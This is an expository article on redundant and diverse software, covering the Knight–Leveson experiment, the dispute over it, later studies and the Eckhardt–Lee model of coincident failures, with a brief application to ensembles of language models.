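# Coincident Failures in Redundant AI Models: What the Theory of Diverse Software Predicts

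## Redundancy, independent failure and the case for several versions

Redundancy, in engineering, means giving a system more components than it needs, so that it keeps working when one of them breaks. Aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals all depend on it. Engineers first developed the technique for hardware, and from the 1970s they tried to extend it to software by having several teams write the same program separately and running the results side by side. Developers of AI systems now do something similar when they put one question to several models and take a vote. How much redundancy helps depends on how often the components fail together, which is much harder to find out than how often each one fails alone.

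The Boeing 777, an airliner that entered service in 1995, shows how redundancy handles hardware failures. Its pilots steer through computers and electrical signals instead of cables ("fly-by-wire"), and it carries three primary flight computers, each with three processing units, or "lanes", that do the same calculation. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) distinguishes components that stop working from components that keep running but give wrong values. A spare is enough for the first kind of failure, so if one flight computer loses power, the other two carry on. A wrong value is harder to handle, because a disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which is right. Bartley's example is a radio altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. The 777 therefore has three of these altimeters, and the computers use the middle reading, which excludes a single value that is too high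 or too low. If a second altimeter then fails and the last two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both.

Redundancy works for hardware because hardware mostly fails for local, physical reasons. When a solder joint cracks in one box, the same joint in the next box may still hold because it has had different wear. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that if components failed independently, engineers could build arbitrarily reliable systems out of arbitrarily unreliable parts, but that complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice.

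### Why a second copy of a program does not help

Software does not wear out. Programs fail because of design faults, which here include mistakes in the specification, the code and even the compiler. A second copy of a program contains the same faults, so an input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) lists several cases in which redundant systems running the same software failed together. On the Ariane 5 rocket, the active navigation unit hit a numeric overflow and shut down, as designed. The backup, with identical hardware and software, had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. At NATS, the British air traffic control provider, a hidden fault brought down the primary flight server and then the secondary server, which ran the same program. The outage affected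 up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei lost all three of its primary flight control computers at touchdown, and with them the automatic brakes and thrust reversers. The crew stopped it with full manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known occurrence of the problem, so a long record without this failure had not ruled out a fault in every copy.

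The obvious remedy is to run programs that are not copies. In papers published in 1977 and 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, computer scientists in Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming. Several teams receive the same specification, and each writes a complete program from it without talking to the others. These programs, called versions, run on the same inputs, and another component, often a simple majority voter, compares their outputs and passes one on. The underlying idea, that two heads are better than one, is old. Littlewood and colleagues say Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, at a time when the word meant people who did calculations.

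The hope was that programmers working independently would make different mistakes. Avizienis himself presented this benefit as a conjecture. A project manager can also deliberately make the teams work differently, for instance by requiring each to use a different programming language, which is called forced diversity.

### How a deterministic program fails at random

A *demand* is one input or task given to the system. For a language model, a demand is a prompt. For a reactor protection system, which only has to act when the plant drifts into danger, a demand is the full history of temperatures, pressures and flow rates during one such episode. A version *fails* on a demand if its output is unacceptable, and its *failure set* is all the demands on which it fails.

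A program is deterministic, at least in principle: if it fails on some demand once, it will fail on that demand every time until somebody repairs it. Talk of its "probability of failure" can therefore sound like a mistake. The chance comes in with the demands. Nobody can know which one will arrive next, and the most anyone can do is to attach a probability to each. That distribution is the *demand profile*. The *probability of failure on demand* is then the total probability of the failure set,

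p = Σ Q(x), summed over every demand x in the failure set,

where Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible demands, all equally likely, and a program fails on ten of them. Its probability of failure on demand is one in 1,000. Each failure has a fixed cause, but an observer sees failures at irregular intervals, about once in a thousand demands. If those ten demands start to arrive ten times as often, the probability rises to one in 100, even though the code is unchanged. A probability of failure on demand therefore describes a version under a particular profile of demands and does not carry over to another profile.

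(Real programs are a little messier. Some software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what else the computer was doing at the time. Littlewood and colleagues treat that as one more reason to use probabilities.)

### The arithmetic of independence

Two arrangements of versions come up often. A *1-out-of-2 system* fails only if both of its versions fail. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, mentions the Canadian CANDU reactors, where two different computer systems trigger two separate shutdown mechanisms, either of which is enough to shut down the reactor. A *2-out-of-3 system* takes a majority vote of three versions and fails if at least two of them fail. A *1-out-of-n system* extends the first arrangement to n versions and fails only if all n fail.

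Both arrangements break down through *coincident failure*, in which two or more versions fail on the same demand, whether or not their wrong outputs match. When the outputs do match, the event is also a *same-answer error*. This is worse for a voter, because two matching wrong answers look like a correct majority, whereas two different wrong answers leave a three-way disagreement that someone might notice.

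Now the tempting part. Two events are statistically independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If versions A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, then

P(A and B both fail) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A majority vote of three such versions fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to p²(3 − 2p). If p is one in 1,000, this is about three in a million. The vote fails more often than the 1-out-of-2 pair because any of three pairs can fail together. Unlike a bare comparison of two outputs, however, it can pick an answer when one version is wrong.

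If two programs failed independently, the second would bring a thousandfold gain in reliability and also reduce the testing needed to demonstrate it. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor must watch a system handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The number rises to 46,000 for one failure in 10,000, a test that engineers completed for the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England, and to about 4.6 million for one in a million. With independent failures, an assessor could test two versions on about 4,600 demands each, multiply their failure probabilities, and claim roughly one failure in a million demands for the pair, without running the 4.6 million demands needed to check that claim directly.

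Everything rests on the multiplication, though. Without the assumption of independence, the rule is

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If A and B each fail on ten of the 10,000 equally likely demands, and one demand is on both lists, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands. That is ten times better than one version alone but a hundred times worse than if the failures were independent. Bishop measures this gap by dividing the actual rate of coincident failure by the product of the separate rates, which gives a ratio of 100 here. Testing each version separately would not reveal the gap, because each still fails once in 1,000 demands. The ratio can also fall below one. If the lists have no demand in common, the pair never fails, which is better than independence.

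### Independent teams and independent failures

The word "independent" has two meanings in this subject, and much of the early optimism came from confusing them. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate" way in which writers on diversity use it. Two versions are built independently if their teams did not communicate, but this does not imply that the versions fail independently. Independent failure means that the probability of both versions failing is the product of their individual failure probabilities, and whether this holds depends on their failure sets and the demand profile.

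Teams that work separately can still produce the same faults, because they all read the same specification. If one team finds a mistake in it, the project manager may also send the same correction to everyone. Bishop describes an experiment of around 1980, at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, in which three teams wrote software to shut down a reactor. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but it accounted for 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the ordinary coding errors but few of the specification faults, which separate teams are most likely to share.

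Separately written programs can fail together for reasons other than a shared specification. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson rejected with high confidence the hypothesis that such programs fail independently. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a mathematical argument for expecting coincident failures wherever some demands are harder than others. A study group that advised Britain's nuclear regulator later accepted that diverse software might do some good, but called claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence "not believable" (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*).

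### Where engineers have used diverse software

Airbus is the best-known user of diverse software. The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system, and Ashmore and colleagues describe how it works. It has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and manufacturers. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, and each combination of computer type and channel has its own program, making four in total. If a computer's two channels disagree by more than a threshold for long enough, that computer drops out and another takes over.

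Airbus built each program to the strictest civil standard of the day and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution. It did not multiply probabilities to justify this design, and the aircraft's certification did not rely on the differences. In the first 1.5 million flight hours, both computers of one type failed once, after the air conditioning broke down. Both came from a batch with a component that could not withstand the heat. The computers of the other type took control. This counts in favour of diversity, although the shared weakness was in the hardware.

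Railway engineers have used diverse programs in signalling, including interlocking, the logic that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Bishop thinks the method suits this application because most of the data are on-or-off values, so correct programs will not disagree over rounding. Correct programs can still disagree when more than one choice is safe. When two trains approach a junction, for example, it may be equally safe to hold either one, and two correct versions could choose differently. The designers therefore have to make the versions agree on one choice.

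In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the record of systems that use several software versions and found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults. They regarded this as weak evidence that the approach worked. Versions had disagreed in service, but a transient hardware fault can cause a disagreement, and identical copies of one program would have caught that fault just as well. There were also too few public data to say whether spending the same money on a single version would have worked as well.

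Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, describes triple redundancy for all the hardware, from computing to hydraulic power. The three lanes in each flight computer use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, and so need different compilers as well, but nearly all of the source code is common: the British study group counted about 2,500 software modules and only about 20 specific to a lane. (Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for each lane, which is hard to square with that count.)

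Boeing's reason, according to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, was that diversity would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. During development of the 7J7, a forerunner project at Boeing, separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that, according to Ashmore and colleagues, this irreparably damaged their independence. Separating teams protects against mistakes that only some of them make, but it also makes wrong requirements harder to catch, and those go into every version.

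Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They can put the same question to several language models and take the majority answer, or have one model do the work and a second one check it. Models used together like this form an *ensemble*, in which each model corresponds to a version. If two models each get 5% of questions wrong, and the questions that one gets wrong are no harder than average for the other, both will be wrong on one question in 400. Under the same assumption, the formula above gives an error rate of about 0.7% for a majority vote of three such models. There is little reason to expect the assumption to hold for models that have learned from much the same text.

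## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Before the mid-1980s, researchers who ran several versions of a program side by side had never done a proper statistical test of whether the versions failed independently. In two early experiments, they counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they would have missed any mistake common to both. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs.

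### How the experiment worked

The programming problem came from an aerospace company. A program in an imaginary anti-missile system receives up to 100 two-dimensional points representing radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs determine which conditions matter and how to combine them with "and" or "or", and the program signals a launch only if all the relevant combinations hold. It must also report its intermediate results, so each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

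Students in advanced computer science classes wrote the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Twenty-one of them had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees, while two had more than five years. They worked in Pascal from the same written requirements, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier three-version project at the Research Triangle Institute revealed ambiguities. The students could use any method or reference book but were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. They asked questions and received answers by e-mail, so that nobody would accidentally give a hint in conversation.

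Each student debugged the program with fifteen sample inputs and any others they chose to write. The program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program. A common set would have removed the same faults from every program, and the experiment was meant to measure shared faults. The test was fairly coarse, since a program that fails on one input in a hundred still has about a 13% chance of passing all 200.

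The main run used one million random demands, drawn from a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic for the application. Each demand represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events came ten minutes apart, a million of them would take about twenty years.

Knight and Leveson checked the answers against a 28th version, the "gold" program, which came from the earlier project and had already been run on several million test cases. A version failed on a demand if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. If the gold program had shared a mistake with all 27 others, nobody would have noticed, but correcting for that could only have raised the number of coincident failures.

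The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average probability of failure on demand was 0.0007. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 demands, a little under 1% of the total. Most of the students had underestimated their programs' reliability, with guesses as low as 75%.

### The test of independence

Versions that fail independently will still fail together now and then, by chance. The test therefore compares the number of coincident failures with the number that chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that version i fails on any demand with its own fixed probability pᵢ, whatever the other versions do. The probability that no version fails on a given demand is then

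P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

where each term in the brackets swaps one version's success for a failure. The remainder, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that at least two versions fail.

Knight and Leveson estimated each version's probability of failure from its failures in the million runs. If the versions failed independently, the chance that none would fail on a given demand would be about 98.1%, and the chance that exactly one would fail about 1.87%. The chance that two or more would fail would be roughly 0.013%, or between 126 and 127 demands in the million. Two or more versions actually failed on 1,255 demands, about ten times as many.

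Chance alone would make the count vary a little from one experiment to the next. Under the null hypothesis the count K follows a binomial distribution, which for n = 1,000,000 demands is very close to a normal one, with a standard deviation here of about 11. The test statistic

z = (K − n·P_more) / √(n·P_more·(1 − P_more))

gives the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. Any value above 2.33 would have justified rejecting independence at the 99% level. The value was 100.51.

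Exactly two versions failed on 551 of the million demands, three on 343, four on 242, five on 73, six on 32, seven on 12 and eight on 2. Three or more versions failed together on 704 demands, but if failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson checked whether shared faults came from bad habits that students had picked up at the same university. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both campuses. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 demands, and two Irvine versions, 12 and 14, also failed on all 71. Other pairs had no failures in common. Version 24, from Irvine, failed on 260 demands, and none of the nine Virginia versions failed on any of them.

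### Different mistakes, same inputs

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Many of the faults confined to one program were ordinary slips. One programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j] in a formula, but the program passed its acceptance test and failed on only 1,297 of the million demands.

The shared faults were subtler. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. The consequences depended on the rest of the program. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those demands.

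Versions that contain the same mistake can fail on different demands. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but because a computer has limited precision, comparing cosines gives wrong answers in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same demand only eight times.

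The reverse also happened, and it matters more for the theory. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found programs that failed on the same inputs because of apparently different logical errors. They attribute this to special cases among the inputs that cause trouble in several parts of the solution.

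Suppose that three radar echoes lie almost on a straight line. One program might go wrong when it fits a circle around them, and another when it calculates the angle between them. The two programmers made different mistakes, in different parts of the code and about different launch conditions, but both programs fail on the same input. A reviewer who compared the two faults line by line would see no connection. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson admit that such cases puzzled them until they stopped looking for a resemblance between the faulty statements and looked at what each program computed for that input.

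A fault can be thought of as a region of inputs on which a program fails. In work reported in Knight (1987), *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, Paul Ammann and Knight mapped some of these regions by varying two coordinates of the radar points and holding everything else fixed. The failing inputs formed solid areas with no correct results inside them. Of the two areas they printed, one was tens of billions of times larger than the other. In a related test, described by Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight shifted the input slightly after a failure and ran the same program again. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed from 0 to 99% of the time. Two versions fail together wherever their regions overlap, which can happen even if their code looks nothing alike. Eckhardt and Lee's model uses probabilities to express the same idea, that some demands are hard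 for every programmer.

### What a vote of three versions achieved

None of this makes redundancy useless. The published counts are enough to work out how an average 2-out-of-3 system would have done. There are 2,925 ways to choose three versions from 27. If exactly two versions fail on a demand, for example, the 25 trios that contain both of them fail too. Averaged over all the trios, a majority vote fails on about 37 demands in a million, while a single version fails on about 702. The vote is therefore some nineteen times as reliable. (The reply gives rounded rates of 0.00004 and 0.0007, which fit.)

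If failures had been independent, however, the average trio would have failed about once in a million demands, an improvement of more than six hundredfold over the average single version. The actual improvement was nineteenfold. The average 1-out-of-2 system failed about 13 times in a million demands, compared with 0.4 under independence.

Some trios did much worse than the average. Version 8 failed on 323 demands, and version 20 failed on all of them. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 demands. A vote of versions 3, 8 and 20 therefore fails at least 325 times, slightly worse than version 8 alone and worse than 18 of the other single versions.

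### The objections from UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, did not accept the result, and neither did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson replied to them publicly nearly five years after first presenting their findings. They quoted the criticisms one after another and were openly irritated.

Part of the dispute was about what the experiment had refuted. Avizienis had conjectured that similar errors in two versions would be improbable, but did not say how improbable. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody can test a claim without a number in it, so they had tested statistical independence, which some practitioners did assume in their calculations. That seems fair, but it also means that their result does not refute the weaker conjecture. One might expect a nineteenfold gain if coincident failures are fairly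 rare but much more common than independence would imply.

The critics also said that their own experiments had given different results. At UCLA, six teams had written a flight control program in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Later testing revealed five more faults, including one identical pair. Knight and Leveson's reply on this point is convincing. They said that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because voters compare outputs and their own programs had shown that different faults can make versions fail together. The UCLA group had published no failure rates and had not tested for independence, so there was no contrary result to explain.

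Avizienis also called the experiment the product of a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had followed his own published definition of the method, which was to have people write several versions independently. The students could choose their own development methods, which is different from having none, and their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of the test inputs, although the experimenters may have picked difficult ones.

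The UCLA programmers had been paid a salary and had worked in pairs for twelve weeks in the summer, whereas Knight and Leveson's students had worked alone on a class project. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why these differences should prevent similar errors. One of their Irvine participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program failed on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student who had none.

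Knight and Leveson's defense of their testing was weaker. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests "completely unacceptable" for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of that standard, but said the acceptance test was only an experimental device, applied after the students had done their own testing. This is hard to reconcile with their 1986 paper, where they called the same test the equivalent of "a very elaborate testing process". They had a better answer in a study of eight versions by Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. Test designers may well overlook the same cases as programmers.

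Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph thought the system fails only when the wrong outputs agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Whether that is right depends on the application. Their paper mentions a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed, which is much better than both programs giving the same wrong answer. The distinction made no difference in this experiment. A later analysis repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values and got identical results, because each value is either true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same value must give the same wrong answer.

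Avizienis and Lyu also argued that the problem was too small to leave much room for diversity. Knight and Leveson's specification had only six pages, while the UCLA specification had 64. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA document was long because it prescribed which algorithms to use. Avizienis and his co-authors had already concluded that they had overspecified part of it. Prescribing the algorithms may prevent some mistakes, but it also makes the versions more alike.

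Avizienis disputed the word "experiment", arguing that it implies a procedure others can repeat. Knight and Leveson had published their specification and an account of their procedure. According to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since used the specification to repeat the experiment with programs written by language models.

The critics' main conjecture was that a stricter development process would have removed most of the shared faults before acceptance. That remains possible. When Knight and Leveson replied, nobody had run the experiment that could settle the question, which was to have programmers build the same application with two development methods and count the coincident failures under each. Brilliant and colleagues doubted that minor changes in the development environment would make much difference, but they were judging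 from the kinds of fault they had seen. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and said that the result "may or may not extend to other programs". Their practical concern was with claims of extreme reliability. American aviation rules in effect allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, and they knew of no evidence that using several versions could guarantee that.

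### Later experiments with human programmers

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on 20 versions of an aerospace program, which 60 programmers from four universities developed and validated. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. The development method was close to the one used at UCLA, and Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that analysed the results. The versions again did not fail independently, and as many as eight failed at once on some of the roughly 920,000 test inputs.

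According to the table in Knight and Leveson's reply, the average NASA version failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average trio on 0.02%, a thirtyfold reduction. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), give a single-version rate of 6.9%. The 0.6% figure looks right, because they also mention a total of almost 100,000 failures, which works out at about half a percent per version.

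Cai and Lyu (the same Lyu who had criticised Knight and Leveson) compared NASA's programs with a new set, written in 2002 by 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The teams wrote the same sensor program in C, from a corrected specification, and repeated some of the old mistakes. In the NASA project, eleven teams had forgotten to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and seventeen years later four teams in Hong Kong did the same. Shared faults were not always in the difficult parts of the program. In both projects, they were most frequent in the module that drives the display, which was one of the easiest, and Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid it too little attention.

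The acceptance test, with about 1,200 inputs, removed most of these faults. Of the 34 finished versions, 30 then ran through 100,000 random demands without failing. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving two versions. Version 34 was involved in all 57. It was a poor program in which somebody had typed in intermediate results by hand to make it pass one particular test.

Cai and colleagues conclude that three versions together were about 15,000 times as reliable as one, but they counted each coincident failure against only one trio, although any pair of versions belongs to 32. With that corrected, a majority vote was about 460 times as reliable as a single version. Their wider range of 900 to 20,000 times rests partly on the same error. Even 460 is far better than Knight and Leveson's nineteen, mainly because only four of the 34 versions ever failed, so a trio picked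 at random seldom contains two of them. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stable specification, better training and a cleaner procedure, which would support Avizienis's earlier claims about development practice. However, the language, team size and programmers' education also changed between the two sensor projects, so the comparison can't show which of these changes made the difference.

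Another surprise in the Hong Kong figures, which the paper does not discuss, is that the total number of coincident failures is close to what independence predicts, while the numbers for some pairs are not. Multiplying the failure rates for every pair of versions and adding up the results gives an expected total of about 63, and 57 occurred. Versions 29 and 34 failed together 32 times, against a prediction of 37. But versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, where independence predicts about 8. Independence also predicts about 17 coincident failures for versions 22 and 29, but there were none, because version 29 failed only in exceptional states of the system, where version 22 was nearly always right.

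## The Eckhardt–Lee model: why independently built versions fail together

Pairs of versions varied so much in the Hong Kong project that measuring one pair doesn't tell an engineer what to expect from the next. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, instead considered the average over all the programs that a given development process might produce. A short proof shows that, unless every demand is equally hard, even teams working in complete isolation will produce versions that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

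### Two random draws

The model has two random steps. First, the environment produces a demand x with probability Q(x), given by the demand profile. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the profile stays the same over time and that each demand is independent of earlier ones.

Second, the development process picks a version. Nobody knows in advance which program a team will write, because the specification, programming language, choice of people and tests only make some programs more likely than others. The model therefore treats the program as a random draw from the population of all programs that the process could produce. The uncertainty outlasts the project. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that engineers can read the finished code but still don't know on which demands it fails. To picture the population, one can think of all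 the programmers who might have taken the job, or imagine running the same project again and again.

The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a version drawn from this population fails on demand x. If θ(x) is 0.2, then one in five of the programs from many repetitions of the project would fail on x. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors".)

Difficulty in this sense may differ from what a programmer finds hard. A trivial special case that half of all programmers forget has a difficulty of 0.5, and an intricate calculation that everybody gets right has a difficulty of zero. The model represents only whether each program succeeds or fails on each demand, not whether two programs contain similar mistakes. It therefore also covers the cases that puzzled Knight and Leveson, in which unrelated faults caused failures on the same input.

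### Why isolation does not bring independence

Take one particular demand x and two teams that have no influence on each other. Each team's version fails on x with probability θ(x). Because the two draws are independent,

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

This is *conditional independence*, which means that for a given demand, knowing whether one version fails doesn't change the probability that the other fails. It is a generous assumption, and Littlewood and colleagues remark that even advocates of diverse software might consider it an unattainable ideal.

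In use, however, nobody fixes the demand. To get the overall probabilities, one has to average over the profile. Writing E for this average,

P(one version fails) = E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x),

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = Σ Q(x) θ(x)².

The average of a square is generally larger than the square of the average. The difference between them is the variance, Var(θ), which measures how much difficulty varies from demand to demand. So

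P(both versions fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is an average of squared distances from the mean, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if θ has the same value on every demand that can occur. Otherwise, two independently built versions fail together more often, on average, than the first term alone would imply.

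Eckhardt and Lee use coins to show how failures can coincide more often than independence predicts, even when neither version affects the other. Suppose two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, because the same condition affects both coins.

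The dependence also has an explanation in terms of evidence. An observer who doesn't know which demand has arrived, and who sees one version fail, has reason to think that the demand is a hard one. The second version faces the same demand, so its failure has become more likely too. Dividing the probability that both fail by the probability that one does gives the size of this effect:

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

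Versions that rarely fail can still be strongly dependent. If θ is 0.3 on every demand, the versions fail often but independently. If θ is zero on 999 demands out of 1,000 and 0.5 on the remaining one, each version fails only once in 2,000 demands, but when one fails, the other also fails half the time. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the variance of θ, not its average level, measures the departure from independence. They add that anyone who multiplies failure rates implicitly assumes that θ is constant.

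In the Knight–Leveson counts, a version failed on average on about 0.07% of demands, but when one version had failed, another failed on the same demand about 1.8% of the time. If the 27 programs are a fair sample of their population, the standard deviation of θ (the square root of the variance) was about 0.0035, five times the mean. When programs are this reliable, a few difficult inputs are enough to make the independence formula badly wrong.

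This fit does not prove that the model is right. Variation in difficulty would produce an excess of coincident failures, but so would a mistake that passed from one team to another.

### An example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that can receive only five demands and a process that can produce only four programs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3.

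| Demand | Probability of the demand | Programs that fail on it | Difficulty θ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | B, C | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | A, B, C | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | D | 0.3 |

To find the difficulty of a demand, one adds up the probabilities of the programs that fail on it. On demand 4, for instance, θ is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weighting each difficulty by the probability of its demand gives the failure probability of a single version:

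E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

For a 1-out-of-2 system, the difficulties have to be squared first:

E[θ²] = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037.

If the two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0058², or about 0.0000336. Under the model, the probability is 0.0037, which is lower than the 0.0058 for a single version but 110 times the figure for independence. Nearly all of the 0.0037 comes from the variance.

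When one version fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time (0.0037 / 0.0058). The chance that any given demand is number 3 or number 4 is less than 1%. But if a version has just failed, the chance that the demand is number 4 rises to 54%, and the chance that it is number 3 rises to 41%. Demand 1 is ruled out, because no program fails on it. The second version is therefore almost certainly facing a demand on which most of the possible programs fail.

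The difficulties depend on the development process as well as on the demands. If the same teams worked in a way that made program D more likely and program C less likely, demands 3 and 4 would become easier and demand 5 harder. Testing also changes the difficulties, as Popov and Littlewood (2004) show in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. If testers recognise every failure and programmers repair each fault without introducing another, θ can only fall, but it may fall much further on some demands than on others, so the variation in difficulty can shrink or grow.

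Suppose every version in the example has to pass a test on demand 4, and the repairs change nothing else. A single version then fails with probability 0.00265 and a pair with probability about 0.0015. Both probabilities have fallen by more than half, but the pair now fails about 213 times as often as it would if failures were independent, up from 110. Because this ratio can worsen while the system improves, an engineer comparing two processes should also look at the whole system's failure probability.

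### Adding more versions

The argument extends to any number of versions. On a fixed demand x, n independently drawn versions all fail with probability θ(x)ⁿ, so a 1-out-of-n system with a perfect mechanism for using whichever version is right fails with average probability E[θⁿ]. Since θ is never greater than one, adding a version never raises this probability.

Adding more versions may help less than one would hope. In the example, the probability that all versions fail is 0.0024 for three versions, 0.0011 for five and 0.00015 for ten. Ten versions are therefore only about 38 times as reliable as one. If failures were independent, the probability for ten would have 22 zeros after the decimal point. Each additional version that fails makes it more likely that the demand is number 4, the hardest, so the chance that the next version also fails rises from 64% towards 70%.

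Here the probability does eventually approach zero, because every demand has some program that handles it correctly. If every program in the population fails on certain demands, θ is 1 for those demands, and so is any power of θ. The failure probability of a 1-out-of-n system then cannot fall below the total probability of those demands. If they make up one demand in 10,000, no number of versions from the same process will bring the system below one failure in 10,000.

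Majority voting also gains less than the independence formula predicts, even when θ is small everywhere. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulties, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable. On almost 99% of demands no version fails, and on the rest θ is between 0.01 and 0.1, with higher values increasingly rare. A single version then fails about twice in 10,000 demands. A majority vote of five versions fails roughly 90 times less often, whereas the independence formula predicts more than two million times less often. Bringing the system below one failure in a billion demands takes seventeen versions under the model, compared with five under the formula.

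### When voting makes things worse

On demand x, a 2-out-of-3 system fails with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, the formula for three independent versions with the difficulty of the demand in place of a fixed failure rate. Averaged over the profile,

P(2-out-of-3 system fails) = E[3θ² − 2θ³].

For the five demands above, the result is about 0.00626, which is worse than the 0.0058 for a single version. The independence formula predicts about 0.0001, which would be 58 times better than a single version.

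To see how three versions can do worse than one, compare them on a single demand. Voting lowers the probability of failure there by

θ − (3θ² − 2θ³) = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ).

The last factor determines the sign. If θ is below one half, most of the possible versions are right, and a vote makes the right answer more likely to win. If θ is above one half, most are wrong, and a vote makes the right answer less likely to win. The vote makes no difference at exactly one half, nor at zero or one, where all versions behave alike.

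In the example, voting helps on demands 2 and 5 and hurts on demands 3 and 4, which arrive more often. The gains add up to about 0.0001 and the losses to about 0.0006. Demand 1 accounts for 99% of the traffic but adds to neither total, because no version fails on it.

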